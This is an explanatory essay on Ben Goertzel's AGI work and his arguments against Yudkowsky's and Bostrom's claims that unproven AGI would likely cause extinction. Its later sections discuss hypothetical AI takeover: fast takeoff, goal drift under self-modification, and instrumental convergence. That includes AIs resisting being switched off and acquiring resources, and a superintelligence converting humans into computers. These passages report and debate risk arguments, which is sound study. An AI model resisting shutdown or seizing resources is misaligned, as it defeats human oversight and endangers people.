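# Ben Goertzel on the singularity and the risk from artificial general intelligence

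## What has Ben Goertzel built, and when does he expect a singularity?

Ben Goertzel is an artificial intelligence researcher and entrepreneur who has been trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) since the 1990s. An AGI is a machine with general abilities at about the human level or beyond, rather than skill at one kind of task such as playing chess. Goertzel has a doctorate in mathematics from Temple University and, according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Godfather of AGI on Why Big Tech Innovation Is Over*, leads the SingularityNET Foundation, TrueAGI and the OpenCog Foundation, among other organizations. He expects human-level machines within a few years and a transformation of human life soon afterwards.

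That transformation is called the singularity, a period of change driven by greater-than-human intelligence and so fast that people cannot foresee what follows. The driver is usually taken to be superintelligence, an intelligence that far exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, quotes at length a calculation from a 1996 essay that illustrates the idea. It assumes that computing speed doubles with every two years of engineering work, and that machines as able as human engineers take over the work. The first doubling takes them two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and the next three months. The intervals (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on) add up to four years, within which the number of doublings has no limit. Real hardware would reach physical limits well before that, and the essay's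 projected date, 2021, has passed. But the early doublings alone would be enough for events to outpace human planning.

That arithmetic came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American theorist who in 2000 co-founded the Singularity Institute for AI (SIAI), now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky set out to design "Friendly AI", a superintelligence that would stay beneficial to humans as it improved itself, and came to believe that AGI built without such a design would very probably kill everyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, brought closely related arguments to a wide readership in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, whose title Goertzel's 2015 essay borrows. Both writers treat AGI as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's future. Goertzel agrees up to a point. In a 2010 essay on the website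 of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he accepted that AGI could in the worst case wipe out humanity. He disputes the inference that it probably will.

### From Webmind to Hyperon

Goertzel came to AI through science fiction and a 1968 book by the physicist Gerald Feinberg, *The Prometheus Project*, which forecast machines smarter than people within a few decades. The academic AI of his student years disappointed him because researchers were writing rules by hand, and he thought it absurd to try to type in everything a mind needs to know. In a series of books in the 1990s, he described the mind as a self-organising collection of patterns that recognise, copy and modify one another, and he defined general intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments.

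His first large attempt to turn this into software was Webmind, a company and a system of the late 1990s. Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023) describe the system in *OpenCog Hyperon* as a population of pattern-recognising agents spread across the internet, with no central controller. The networks and computers of the day could not support it. Its successor, the Novamente Cognition Engine, kept the philosophy but reorganised the program. It cycled through kinds of mental work, each acting on one shared store of knowledge, whereas Webmind had cycled through agents that each did several kinds. The new design suited ordinary computers better, and Novamente led to research papers and limited commercial uses in language processing and signal analysis.

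In 2008 Goertzel's team released large parts of Novamente as an open-source project called OpenCog. SIAI and the company Novamente LLC supplied the seed money, and Goertzel for a time held the title of director of research at SIAI. By about 2020 the developers had found that OpenCog was hard to use and did not scale. When Alexey Potapov and Vitaly Bogdanov connected it to the deep-learning library Torch, it ran far more slowly than the neural networks it was supposed to work with. They and others decided to rebuild it almost from scratch, under the name Hyperon.

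Goertzel also did much to establish AGI as a named field. He edited the book *Artificial General Intelligence*, which he dates to 2005. Springer dates its edition to 2007, and IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* says he popularised the term that year, at the suggestion of Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, so 2007 is the safer date to cite. Goertzel says he has led the annual AGI research conference since 2006. The series held its 18th meeting in Reykjavik in August 2025, where Goertzel (2025), in *OpenCog Hyperon*, presented the system as a practical path to AGI. Counting back one meeting a year puts the first numbered conference in 2008, so 2006 presumably refers to an earlier workshop.

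### How the system works

OpenCog and Hyperon are built around the Atomspace, which stores knowledge as a graph. In an ordinary graph, a link joins two points, as in "Tom – is a – cat". The Atomspace is a metagraph, in which a link can join any number of points and can also attach to other links. This lets the system directly represent a statement about a statement, such as "Anna doubts that Tom is a cat". Both links and points can carry labels, which can be types, numbers or other pieces of graph.

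Hyperon also stores programs in the Atomspace. Expressions in its programming language, MeTTa, are ordinary data there, and the interpreter can also run them as instructions for rewriting parts of the Atomspace. A MeTTa program can therefore inspect and change itself and other programs. Potapov gives this as the main reason for not writing Hyperon as a library in an existing language, since the system can reason over knowledge in the Atomspace but not over Python code.

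Goertzel and colleagues illustrate pattern matching, the basic operation, with a toy program. The program puts three facts into the Atomspace: Sam is a frog, Tom is a cat, and Sophia is a robot. It then runs a query with a pattern to look for ("$x is a robot", where $x is a blank) and a pattern to return ("I know $x the robot"). The interpreter compares the first pattern with each stored fact. "Sam is a frog" and "Tom is a cat" don't match, because "frog" and "cat" differ from "robot" and none of these words is a blank. "Sophia is a robot" matches if $x stands for Sophia, so the interpreter puts Sophia in place of $x in the second pattern and returns "I know Sophia the robot". If a stored fact also contains blanks, the interpreter looks for values that make the pattern and the fact identical, and the match fails if one blank would have to stand for two different things.

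Logic programming languages have done this much for decades. The system's reasoning engine, Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), adds uncertainty. It gives each statement a strength, which is roughly a probability, and a confidence, which reflects the amount of evidence for it. Suppose the Atomspace contains "Sophia is a robot" at strength 0.95 and "robots run on batteries" at 0.9, and that 10% of the things represented there are robots and 20% run on batteries. PLN's simplest deduction rule combines two cases. If Sophia is a robot, the chance that she runs on batteries is 0.9. If she isn't, the chance is the rate among non-robots, which is (0.2 − 0.1 × 0.9) / 0.9, or about 0.12. Weighting the two cases gives 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.12, so the system can add "Sophia runs on batteries" to the Atomspace at about 0.86. The rule assumes that Sophia is as likely to run on batteries as any other robot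 if she is one, and as any other non-robot if she isn't. That kind of assumption is often false, and the resulting errors can build up over a long chain of deductions.

Goertzel does not expect logic alone to produce a mind. Other methods work on the same graph, including neural networks for perception and language, evolutionary algorithms that breed small programs and keep the better ones, and an attention system called Economic Attention Networks (ECAN), which distributes computing effort among these processes. He hopes this will produce what he calls "cognitive synergy", in which a method that gets stuck can pass the problem to another. For example, a reasoner that lacks a premise might call on a learning algorithm to search raw data for a regularity. The system stores explicit goals in the Atomspace as statements it can examine and refine. The designers also want goals that nobody wrote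 down to arise from the system's self-organisation. Goertzel took this idea from the philosopher David Weinbaum, who holds that an intelligent system makes and drops goals as it grows and that pursuing a fixed goal is not the core of intelligence.

There is little public evidence on whether the synergy happens in Hyperon. At a 2022 workshop Jonathan Warrell showed a very short MeTTa implementation of a branch of set theory in which sets can contain themselves, which is evidence that the language is expressive, though not that the system is intelligent. UX Magazine's introduction to an interview with Goertzel mentions a fast MeTTa compiler "now landing" and a version of the Atomspace that runs across many machines. Goertzel's 2026 post *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network* gives the fullest recent inventory: the Atomspace, MeTTa, PLN, ECAN, a framework for training neural networks by a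 nonstandard method, and OmegaClaw, a software agent that joins a large language model to Hyperon components for long-term memory and symbolic reasoning. He calls the infrastructure "early but scalable" and says his colleagues are still building the human-level architecture on top of it. After some 25 years of work across four systems, he can point to a coherent design and working tools. But the post gives no benchmark score for any part and no measured result to suggest that combining the methods yields general intelligence, and the one agent listed relies on a language model for part of its ability.

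### The forecasts and their record

Goertzel has put dates on AGI for two decades.

| When he said it | Forecast for human-level AGI | Years implied |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 and soon after | Ten years, "if we really, really try" | About 2016, given the effort |
| 2015 | One to two decades | 2025 to 2035 |
| October 2025 | Roughly 2029, possibly a little sooner | 2029 or just before |
| 2026, in a debate | 2029, though it might be 2027 or 2032 | 2027 to 2032 |
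| 2026, in the OpenBGI post | As soon as 12–18 months, or "easily" 36–48 | 2027–28, or 2029–30 |

The oldest entry comes from a group of talks that includes "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity" in 2006. In the 2026 debate *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, the interviewer and publisher, Liron Shapira, suggested that Goertzel had been about a decade early. Goertzel replied that the forecast had a condition the world had not met, because serious money arrived only after ChatGPT. This is a fair reading of the title, but it makes the forecast very hard to prove wrong. Ten years of trying, counted from ChatGPT's release in late 2022, would end in 2032, which has not yet passed. However, most of the effort has gone into large language models, which Goertzel thinks cannot reach AGI by themselves, so success by 2032 would not obviously vindicate what he had in mind in 2006.

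In a survey that Goertzel helped to run, AGI enthusiasts were more cautious than he was. At AGI-09, the 2009 conference in Washington, Goertzel, his father Ted Goertzel and the risk researcher Seth Baum asked 21 attendees when AI would pass a Turing test, handle third-grade schoolwork, do Nobel-quality science and surpass humans. Attendees gave dates at several levels of confidence, with and without a huge increase in funding. For the Turing test, the median answers were a 10% chance by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. The respondents disagreed about the order in which AI would reach the milestones, and most favoured designs that integrate several methods, as OpenCog does. They doubted that massive funding would bring the dates forward by much, which is hard to reconcile with the view that AGI was ten years away because too little effort was going into it. The respondents were few and had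 chosen to attend an AGI conference, so their answers are weak evidence of expert opinion at large.

The 2015 forecast has aged better. In the surveys Bostrom had collected, experts on average expected human-level AGI around the middle of the century, three to four decades away. Goertzel expected it in one to two decades, and opinion has since moved a long way towards him. His later dates follow those of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who in 2005 extrapolated the growth of computing power to predict human-level AI in 2029 and a singularity in 2045. Goertzel accepts the 2029 date but expects the singularity to follow in far less than 16 years. When Shapira asked how Kurzweil could have known that the world would try just hard enough, Goertzel answered that the curves already included investors' usual habit of rushing in once a technology has proved itself. That is plausible, but hard to reconcile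 with his earlier "ten years if we try", which made the date depend on effort rather than treating effort as part of the trend.

Goertzel's shortest forecast, 12 to 18 months, deserves the most scepticism. It appears in a post written to recruit staff and investors for OpenBGI, his new organisation, and it depends on an architecture his team has not finished.

### Language models and the claim that AGI has arrived

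Goertzel has said consistently that large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, will not become AGI just by being scaled up. In January 2023 he wrote in his newsletter that ChatGPT was perhaps "a teensy bit" of progress towards human-level AGI, and in October 2024 he called OpenAI's reasoning model o1 a big step, "but not exactly towards AGI". A year later he wrote in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* that "of course" scaled-up language models would not get there, though the same trends in hardware and research would probably produce something that did. Fortune (2025) reported a similar view from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Goertzel's position is milder, since he would keep a language model inside an AGI as a kind of knowledge oracle, with some other system doing the thinking.

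In the debate with Shapira, Goertzel said that language models ground their reasoning poorly in observed reality, remember badly, and create little, because they recombine their training data in shallow ways. He particularly stressed their lack of continual learning. Developers train a model and freeze it before use, whereas a brain keeps changing as it works. Leaving the training switched on does not solve this, because a neural network that learns new material tends to overwrite the old, a failure known as catastrophic forgetting. In the OpenBGI post, Goertzel added that over the last two generations of models, ten times the computing power had only about doubled performance on benchmarks and had not produced the kind of generalisation that AGI researchers care about.

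OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, said that AGI had arrived (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said the same. One week later the AGI Society, which Goertzel leads and which runs the AGI conference, compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence. The society published the comparison in its own name, so it does not count as Goertzel's personal verdict.

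According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. It scored lower on some tests of extended practical work, with 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The most telling result for Goertzel's argument is on ARC-AGI-3, where a system must work out the goal and rules of unfamiliar environments without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning from one step to the next. It also needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

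That gap of 37 points supports Goertzel's view that memory matters, but the way it was closed fits less well with his proposed remedy. He had told Shapira that adding memory to a language model does not go far enough, yet the model closed the gap using its own saved reasoning, with no knowledge graph or probabilistic logic. ARC-AGI-3 also measures something close to the generalisation that he said was not improving. In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a still harder case for Goertzel because such work is difficult to describe as shallow recombination. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, notes that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the machine-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

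Before either event, Goertzel told Shapira that in mathematics and programming the language model works in a loop with a proof checker or a code interpreter, which supplies the contact with reality that the model lacks. On that account, the successes of 2026 belong to hybrid systems and do not refute his claim about pure scaling. This reply is sound, but it defends only a narrow claim, which the leading laboratories no longer contest in practice, since they too surround their models with tools and memory. The broader claim, that a language model cannot be the centre of an AGI, looks weaker than it did in October 2025. His strongest remaining argument concerns continual learning, since high scores from a frozen model do not show that it could learn a job over months as a person does.

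The field has no accepted test for AGI. The AGI Society made this its central observation, and added that neither Brockman nor Huang had given a definition or a threshold. ARC Prize, which runs ARC-AGI-3, cautions that a perfect score would not prove AGI. OpenAI's charter, as quoted by Hanna and Bender (2025) in *The Myth of AGI*, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Hanna and Bender think the term is too vague to refer to any particular technology, and Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, observes that its meaning has drifted since it was a technical term. Goertzel has contributed to this drift. He first defined general intelligence in terms of complex goals, but later decided, under Weinbaum's influence, that it may be "somewhat nebulous" and needs no crisp definition, which will make his 2029 forecast easy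 to defend whatever happens.

Eleven days after Astra's release, Goertzel (2026) wrote in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* that people in the field had always expected the technology to one day come close enough to human-level generality to alarm senators and unsettle stock markets. "Well, here we are," he added. This implies that AGI is near, but unlike Brockman, he does not claim that it has arrived.

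## Why does he reject the claim that AGI without proven safety would probably kill everyone?

Goertzel first heard the case against building AGI from Yudkowsky, who visited Webmind's office in New York in 2000. Goertzel recalled in 2025 that Yudkowsky tried to persuade the company to stop, or at least to think hard about how to make an AGI good for everyone. Yudkowsky also showed him Flare, a programming language he was developing to build AGI. Goertzel sees a decades-long contradiction in Yudkowsky warning against AGI while trying to build it. But the two positions are compatible if a carefully designed AGI would be safe and a carelessly designed one fatal, which is roughly what Yudkowsky came to believe.

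In his 2015 essay, Goertzel recalled that Yudkowsky had been more excited than frightened in those years and had hoped to build a reliably friendly AGI before anyone built an unfriendly one. Yudkowsky's confidence fell as he found how hard it was to define "friendly" and to make a machine keep its goals while it redesigns itself.

The two men's projects came closest in 2008, when SIAI helped to pay for OpenCog and Goertzel became its Director of Research. In 2010 he wrote that he took the title while SIAI was funding OpenCog, but in 2025 he called himself "Head of Research" and placed the job in the "early aughts". The earlier account is better supported, since he wrote it within about two years of the events, and in late 2010 a reader of the web forum LessWrong noticed that SIAI's website still gave him the title. He never directed any SIAI research apart from OpenCog. After Michael Vassar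 replaced Tyler Emerson as SIAI's head, the institute decided that OpenCog lay outside its focus, and Goertzel gave up the title but stayed on as an adviser.

### The Scary Idea

He was still an adviser on 29 October 2010, when he published a post called "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)". Readers who shared SIAI's views had been telling him they hoped OpenCog would fail, so that it would not kill everybody. One compared going ahead without complete certainty of safety to committing the Holocaust. Goertzel called the belief behind these comments the "Scary Idea". It holds that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a "provably non-dangerous" design, or something close to it, will very probably cause human extinction.

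He said that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had found no clear argument for this, so he put one together himself from four premises, which he set out in the copy of the post on the website of IEET:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not care about humans.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values would probably soon lose its respect for them.
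- Once AGI reaches a certain level, a fast takeoff is fairly likely, and people could do little to stop it. (A fast or "hard" takeoff is a jump from early AGI to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days.)
- A fast takeoff from any design not proved Friendly would very probably produce a system with no respect for humans' right to exist.

Goertzel found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible. He wondered whether enough real-world intelligence brings a sense of connection with other beings, but was no surer of this than of its opposite. He disagreed more firmly with the claim that human values are fragile. He thought they were robust because they have changed throughout history and already take many forms. He accepted that a fast takeoff could happen but did not know how to estimate the odds. He also had no strong sense of how a takeoff would turn out if it began with an AGI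 that seemed friendly but had not been proven so. He expected the answer to depend on features of AGI that researchers would discover by experimenting with early systems.

Goertzel's main complaint was that SIAI had shown extinction to be possible and then talked as if it were likely. In an invented example, a fast takeoff has a 60% chance of following advanced AGI, and 80% of takeoffs from unproven designs end in extinction. The risk by this route is then 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%. With figures of 20% and 30%, it is 6%. Goertzel's answers are consistent with either result, because he declined to estimate either probability. He therefore had good grounds for saying that SIAI had not shown the risk to be high, but none for saying that it was low. One LessWrong commenter argued that a 1% chance of extinction is far above the tiny probabilities that people can sensibly ignore, since events with a 1%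 chance happen quite often.

### Can anyone prove that an AGI is safe?

Goertzel doubts that anyone can prove an AGI safe, though the Scary Idea would matter less if a safe design were within reach. A proof applies to an idealised mathematical computer, but real computers obey physical laws. Physicists' understanding of those laws changes, so a later discovery could undermine a proof based on today's physics. A proof also cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought to include. His deliberately outlandish example is an alien race that will eat us once humanity reaches an IQ of 333.

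Another, more practical objection is that nobody knows how to define everyday ideas of safety or friendliness precisely enough to prove that a system will always pursue them. People mostly grasp human values through experience and empathy rather than explicit rules, so Goertzel expects an AGI to learn them best by dealing with people, a process that comes with no guarantees. He also suspects that any system that reaches high intelligence with a realistic amount of computing power will be somewhat unpredictable.

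Readers on LessWrong replied that he had the wrong kind of proof in mind. They said that the AGI would prove to itself, before each change to its own code, that the new version would keep its values, and that nobody hoped to prove it would have good effects on the physical world. This largely answers the objections about physics and aliens, because the AGI's proof would concern only its own reasoning. It doesn't make the values any easier to state.

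Goertzel thought that a proof of this narrower kind might not be so hard if part of the system stayed fixed. His design for such a system, described in *GOLEM* (Goertzel, 2014), is an outer framework that can wrap around many kinds of AGI. The framework holds the original goal, while the programs inside it, which do the thinking, are free to change. Suppose the goal is to reduce deaths from malaria, and the system finds a possible replacement for its own planning program. A specialised component that estimates probabilities forecasts malaria deaths with the old program and with the new one. The framework installs the new program only if the forecast shows fewer deaths with it. The planner can become far more intelligent this way, but the framework judges every replacement by the same standard.

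The safeguard depends on good forecasts and on the system never finding a way to alter the framework. It would also preserve a badly chosen goal as reliably as a good one. Goertzel calls his argument for GOLEM "informal but careful" and claims only that the design may be able to keep its goals. In 2010 he thought it was closer to a provably Friendly AI than anything SIAI had made public, but "horribly computationally inefficient". The system would have to search through a huge number of possible programs and forecast the effects of each serious candidate, which would take far more computation than running an AGI such as OpenCog.

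Goertzel (2024) continues his work on the problem in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, where he looks for a practical way to let an AGI rewrite its software and hardware while preserving certain critical features. The title covers goals that change at a moderate pace as well as stable ones. This is a weaker aim than GOLEM's, and it fits his belief that a growing mind revises what it wants. The paper also shows that he, like MIRI, takes the loss of goals through self-modification seriously, even though he rejects MIRI's standard of proof.

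In May 2024 Goertzel went further in a post titled "Provably Safe AGI is Potentially a Very Dangerous Concept", which responded to a proposal for "guaranteed safe AI" by the researcher known as davidad and many co-authors. A month later he discussed the subject with Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who wants mathematical proofs to govern what AI systems can do. According to *Guaranteed Safe AI Systems* (Hiller, 2024), Omohundro proposed "provable contracts", which would block a dangerous action unless the AI met specific safety conditions. A DNA synthesiser, for instance, might not run without a proof that the requested sequence was harmless. This is a more modest target than proving that an AI is friendly, because it only requires defining harm for one machine at a time.

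Goertzel objected that the new hardware and software could cost hundreds of billions of dollars and that such a system would be hard to impose on a decentralised industry. Omohundro expected progress in automated theorem proving to make verification much cheaper, but that would not remove the cost of building the new hardware or the difficulty of getting the industry to adopt it.

### How fast would a takeoff be?

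Goertzel's view of takeoff is closer to MIRI's than his disagreement with the Scary Idea suggests. In 2010 he thought a fast takeoff was very unlikely until some AGI had "very obviously" shown the general intelligence of a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that level to be somewhat gradual. He did not say progress would stay gradual beyond that level, and by 2015 he expected a singularity to follow it in well under 16 years.

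Goertzel had argued for one part of this, the intelligence explosion, in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), written with Richard Loosemore, another AGI researcher. The paper takes its central idea from the mathematician I. J. Good, who observed in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual task. A machine better than people at all such tasks could therefore design a still better machine, which could do the same. Loosemore and Goertzel add that the AGI must understand its own design, so a household robot of ordinary human ability would not be enough. The explosion starts when an AGI able to do the work of a good AI researcher "turns up for work" at an AGI laboratory.

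They define an explosion as a rise from human level to 100 or 1,000 times that level. At the upper figure, a machine could go from school physics to the theory of relativity in a day. They then take up a list of possible bottlenecks drawn up by the futurist Anders Sandberg:

- **Money.** Investors and governments would rush to fund any working AGI of this kind.
- **Software.** If the AGI's own code proved too complex to improve, it could run the same code on faster hardware.
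- **Hardware.** An AGI that needed a supercomputer would be slow to multiply, but only at first. Once hardware became cheaper, one trained expert could become a whole community of experts by copying.
- **Communication.** Signals in the brain are slow, with roughly a millisecond between them, so electronic parts could speed up a brain-like design a thousandfold before bandwidth or the speed of light became a serious limit.

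The slowness of physical experiments is the most serious obstacle on the list. An AGI that thinks a thousand times faster may still have to wait for a crystal to grow. Loosemore and Goertzel reply that people in laboratories today complain about a shortage of good scientists, not about the slowness of nature. They argue that it would be a strange coincidence if research were already limited by both. This is good reason to expect that more intelligence would speed up research at first. But it does not show whether experiments would limit research to twice today's pace or a thousand times it, and an explosion as they define it needs something near the higher figure.

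Springer published the essay as a book chapter in 2012, together with a reply by the futurist Peter Bishop. Bishop argued that people do not understand the design of their own minds and might create an AGI without understanding its design either. If the AGI were a neural network, it might be no better than people at explaining itself. He also complained that Loosemore and Goertzel had never said how fast an explosion has to be. If humans did create an AGI, he noted, it would be our only example of an intelligent species creating another intelligence, and it would have taken some 50,000 years. He thought development was probable but left open whether it would be explosive.

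The 50,000 years are weak evidence, since for nearly all of that time nobody had a computer or was trying. Bishop's remark about neural networks was more perceptive, as developers now build very capable systems whose workings they cannot fully explain. Even so, AI is already helping to improve AI. Goertzel points out in his 2026 post *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* that each generation of coding agents helps to build the next. An AGI's understanding of its own design may therefore not be the "absolute prerequisite" for an intelligence explosion that he and Loosemore thought it was. If so, an explosion could begin earlier than they assumed, while both people and the AI understood less about what was changing.

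Bishop was also right that the essay leaves the speed open. It says that even a century-long rise to 1,000 times human level would count. An AGI might take five years to double its intelligence, or two months. The essay says the shorter time is more likely if the first AGI is open-source software running on ordinary hardware, because anyone could then add more machines. Goertzel wants Hyperon to be much like this, so by his own earlier reasoning, its success would make a sudden takeoff more likely. In the 2026 post he says that nobody knows how fast takeoff will be, and that Hyperon's improvements would come in small steps that people can inspect. But inspection takes time, and people would have less and less time for it if the system doubled its intelligence every two months.

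Shapira titled one part of their 2026 debate "FOOM in a Matter of Months". "FOOM" is slang for an explosive takeoff. A takeoff over months would be too slow to count as fast in the strict sense, but it would give governments very little time to react.

Very little of the disagreement with MIRI is therefore about speed. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012) opens with a list by Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's director, of what the two seemed to agree on. The list includes a complete transformation of the world by AGI "after a slow or hard takeoff" and the need for careful effort to make it go well. Goertzel's gradual climb would give researchers time to study the ethics of weaker systems before anything irreversible happens. This helps only if the lessons still hold for much stronger systems, and if the researchers know what they want those systems to value.

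### The reply about specifying values

The most important reply on LessWrong concerned the second of these conditions. One reader objected that Goertzel had misdescribed the premise about fragile values by taking it to mean that an AGI with roughly human values would soon drift away from them. The reader thought the greater problem was that it is very hard to give a machine roughly human values in the first place, and that most people who set out to build AGI underestimate the difficulty. Goertzel's reply that human values have survived centuries of change does not answer this objection, because those changes took place in human brains, which share most of their basic drives. A machine would not have those drives unless somebody managed to supply them.

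The objection also makes the point about random minds much less important. Another reader noted that a programmer who writes accounting software does not pick a program at random, yet the first version almost always has bugs. The reader asked how anyone could be sure that the part of an AGI responsible for not killing people would have none. An AGI could perhaps repair its own faults, but only if it agreed with its makers about what counts as a fault.

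Goertzel had conceded much of this. In the same post he called human value "nebulous and fuzzy and ever-shifting" and said this was one reason nobody could prove an AGI safe. The reader who raised the problem of specification thought this fuzziness was a reason for more alarm. Goertzel's solution is to teach an AGI values through interaction, as parents do. A commenter, Frank Adamek, replied that what a teacher can get across depends on the pupil's mind. Children are born wanting approval, and they still ignore many of their parents' rules. A tiger raised with great affection may still bite off its handler's arm. Teaching may well work on an AGI, but parents start with a receptive child, and the hard part is building an AGI that is receptive too.

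In the LessWrong thread *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)* (2010), participants discussed at length Goertzel's suggestion that intelligence might bring concern for others. One argued that a very intelligent AGI would cooperate with humans out of self-interest, because a partnership that lasts indefinitely is worth more than a single gain from destroying the partner. Another appealed to comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at everything. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary still benefits from hiring one, because time spent typing is time away from surgery.

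A commenter called Nesov pointed out that the principle covers only the choice between trading with someone and leaving them alone, and omits the option of turning them into something more useful. A superintelligence that could easily convert humans and their resources into more computers might gain more from that than from any trade. This seems a sound answer to the economic argument, though it doesn't show that an AGI would want to do this, only that self-interest could not be relied on to prevent it.

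Like Goertzel, some other readers could not find a short, orderly statement of the Scary Idea, and one urged SIAI to make writing it a high priority. Others thought his reconstruction matched what they had been reading for years and were puzzled that he found the argument obscure.

Goertzel said he was less worried about the Scary Idea than about "nasty people" who might use early AGIs for destruction, or might hastily build a superhuman AGI that "does bad things of its own volition". One reader asked how the second danger differs from the Scary Idea. The character of the builders is different, but in both cases the danger comes from an AGI whose makers did not secure its values. Goertzel's confidence must therefore rest on careful builders creating superhuman AGI first.

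### His answer to "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published a book-length version of the argument in September 2025. Goertzel responded at the start of October and said his response had largely the same upshot as his 2010 post. He agreed that nobody can know for certain that AGI will not cause human extinction, but again accused Yudkowsky of leaping from that to near-certainty that it will.

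He had also become firmer about random minds, writing that choosing one would be a "very bizarre and difficult thing to do". He argued that people will instead build "mind children", which start out with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some humans. In his view, what happens next will depend on things people can influence, such as the system's design, who owns it, and the work it does while it is learning. This answers the argument about random minds, but it assumes that builders can put human values into a machine, which the LessWrong readers had disputed 15 years earlier.

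Goertzel also overstated the book's claim when he described it as "treating beneficial AGI as impossible". The claim is about superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current technologies", as a reader pointed out below his essay. Developers today train neural networks rather than design their inner workings piece by piece, so they can reward good behaviour without knowing what goals produce it. This argument does not assume that a mind is chosen at random. Goertzel could have replied that it does not apply to his own system, Hyperon, because he too distrusts language models as a basis for AGI and says he is designing Hyperon for self-understanding and moral agency. He would need evidence that Hyperon's goals are easier to set and check than those of a neural network, but the essay offers only his expectation that its design makes good outcomes more likely.

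MIRI does not appear to have answered him directly. Max Harms, one of its alignment researchers, wrote a detailed response to another critic of the book, the philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog.

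## What does his 2015 essay argue against Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence?

In 2012 Goertzel was still waiting for someone at SIAI to write out the Scary Idea as a careful philosophical argument. In their dialogue, Muehlhauser agreed that such a document was overdue and mentioned that Bostrom's forthcoming book "should be good". Goertzel's 2015 essay on that book is his most detailed discussion of the risk. He called the book excellent but thought that Yudkowsky had already voiced all of its big ideas. He therefore answered them together, reducing their position, "a bit crudely", to six tenets.

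| Tenet | Goertzel's verdict |
|---|---|
| 1. Known physics very probably allows superintelligence. | Tends to agree |
| 2. Machines that improve themselves are a very likely route to it. | Tends to agree |
| 3. People will usually find it very hard to predict where a self-improving superhuman intelligence will go. | Tends to agree |
| 4. An AGI that starts with human-friendly goals and can freely modify itself will probably end up with different ones. | Tends to agree |
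| 5. A self-modifying superintelligence will most likely pursue goals that have little in common with human values. | Partly agrees |
| 6. This would quite likely end the human race, since the superintelligence would care about people no more than builders care about ants under a construction site. | "Not so much" |

Tenet 4 fits Yudkowsky better than Bostrom. As Goertzel himself reports, Bostrom expects superintelligences to protect their goals from change, so the danger is that they will keep a bad goal rather than drift from a good one.

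It is also hard to tell which step of the argument Goertzel rejects. In the list of six, he half accepts that a superintelligence would not share human values but objects to the claim that extinction would follow. Later he reduces the argument to three steps and identifies a different weak point, the claim that the AGIs people build, and their descendants, will probably be indifferent to humans. He says only that nobody can know whether indifference would be fatal, since advanced AGIs might go off to some "alternative playground" and leave people alone.

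### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that "more or less any level of intelligence could in principle" go with "more or less any final goal". Goertzel objects to the words "in principle". He writes that the laws of thermodynamics would in principle let your head reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken with a passion for the writings of Chairman Mao, and nobody worries about that. He is more interested in which goals very intelligent minds will have in practice. He also doubts that a single scale can rank all minds by "level", and he suspects that some kinds of intelligence suit some goals much better than others.

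The thesis does not answer that, but it has a narrower use. Some people hope that any machine clever enough to be dangerous would also be too wise to do harm. The mere possibility of a clever machine with harmful goals is enough to show that nobody can count on this. The chicken comparison also assumes what it should prove. Physicists can calculate that the chicken is extremely improbable, but nobody can do the same calculation for an AGI with a harmful goal.

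Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate aims are "likely to be pursued by a broad spectrum of situated intelligent agents". For example, an AI built to cure malaria and an AI built to calculate digits of pi would both do better with more computers, and neither could finish if somebody switched it off. Goertzel asks whether the "broad spectrum" covers 90% of the minds that might exist or 0.01%, and says nobody knows enough to give even a rough figure. He suspects that Bostrom, like Omohundro in a similar argument in 2008, is projecting human drives onto machines, much as a dog might suppose that super-dogs would live for meat, sex and running around in fields.

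But Bostrom's AI, unlike a dog that wants meat for its own sake, wants computers only because they help with something else. His argument doesn't depend on human or animal drives, but it does depend on the AI planning ahead and having a goal big enough for extra resources to matter. A critic would do better to question those two conditions. For example, an AI that wants only to finish today's translation has little use for a second data centre.

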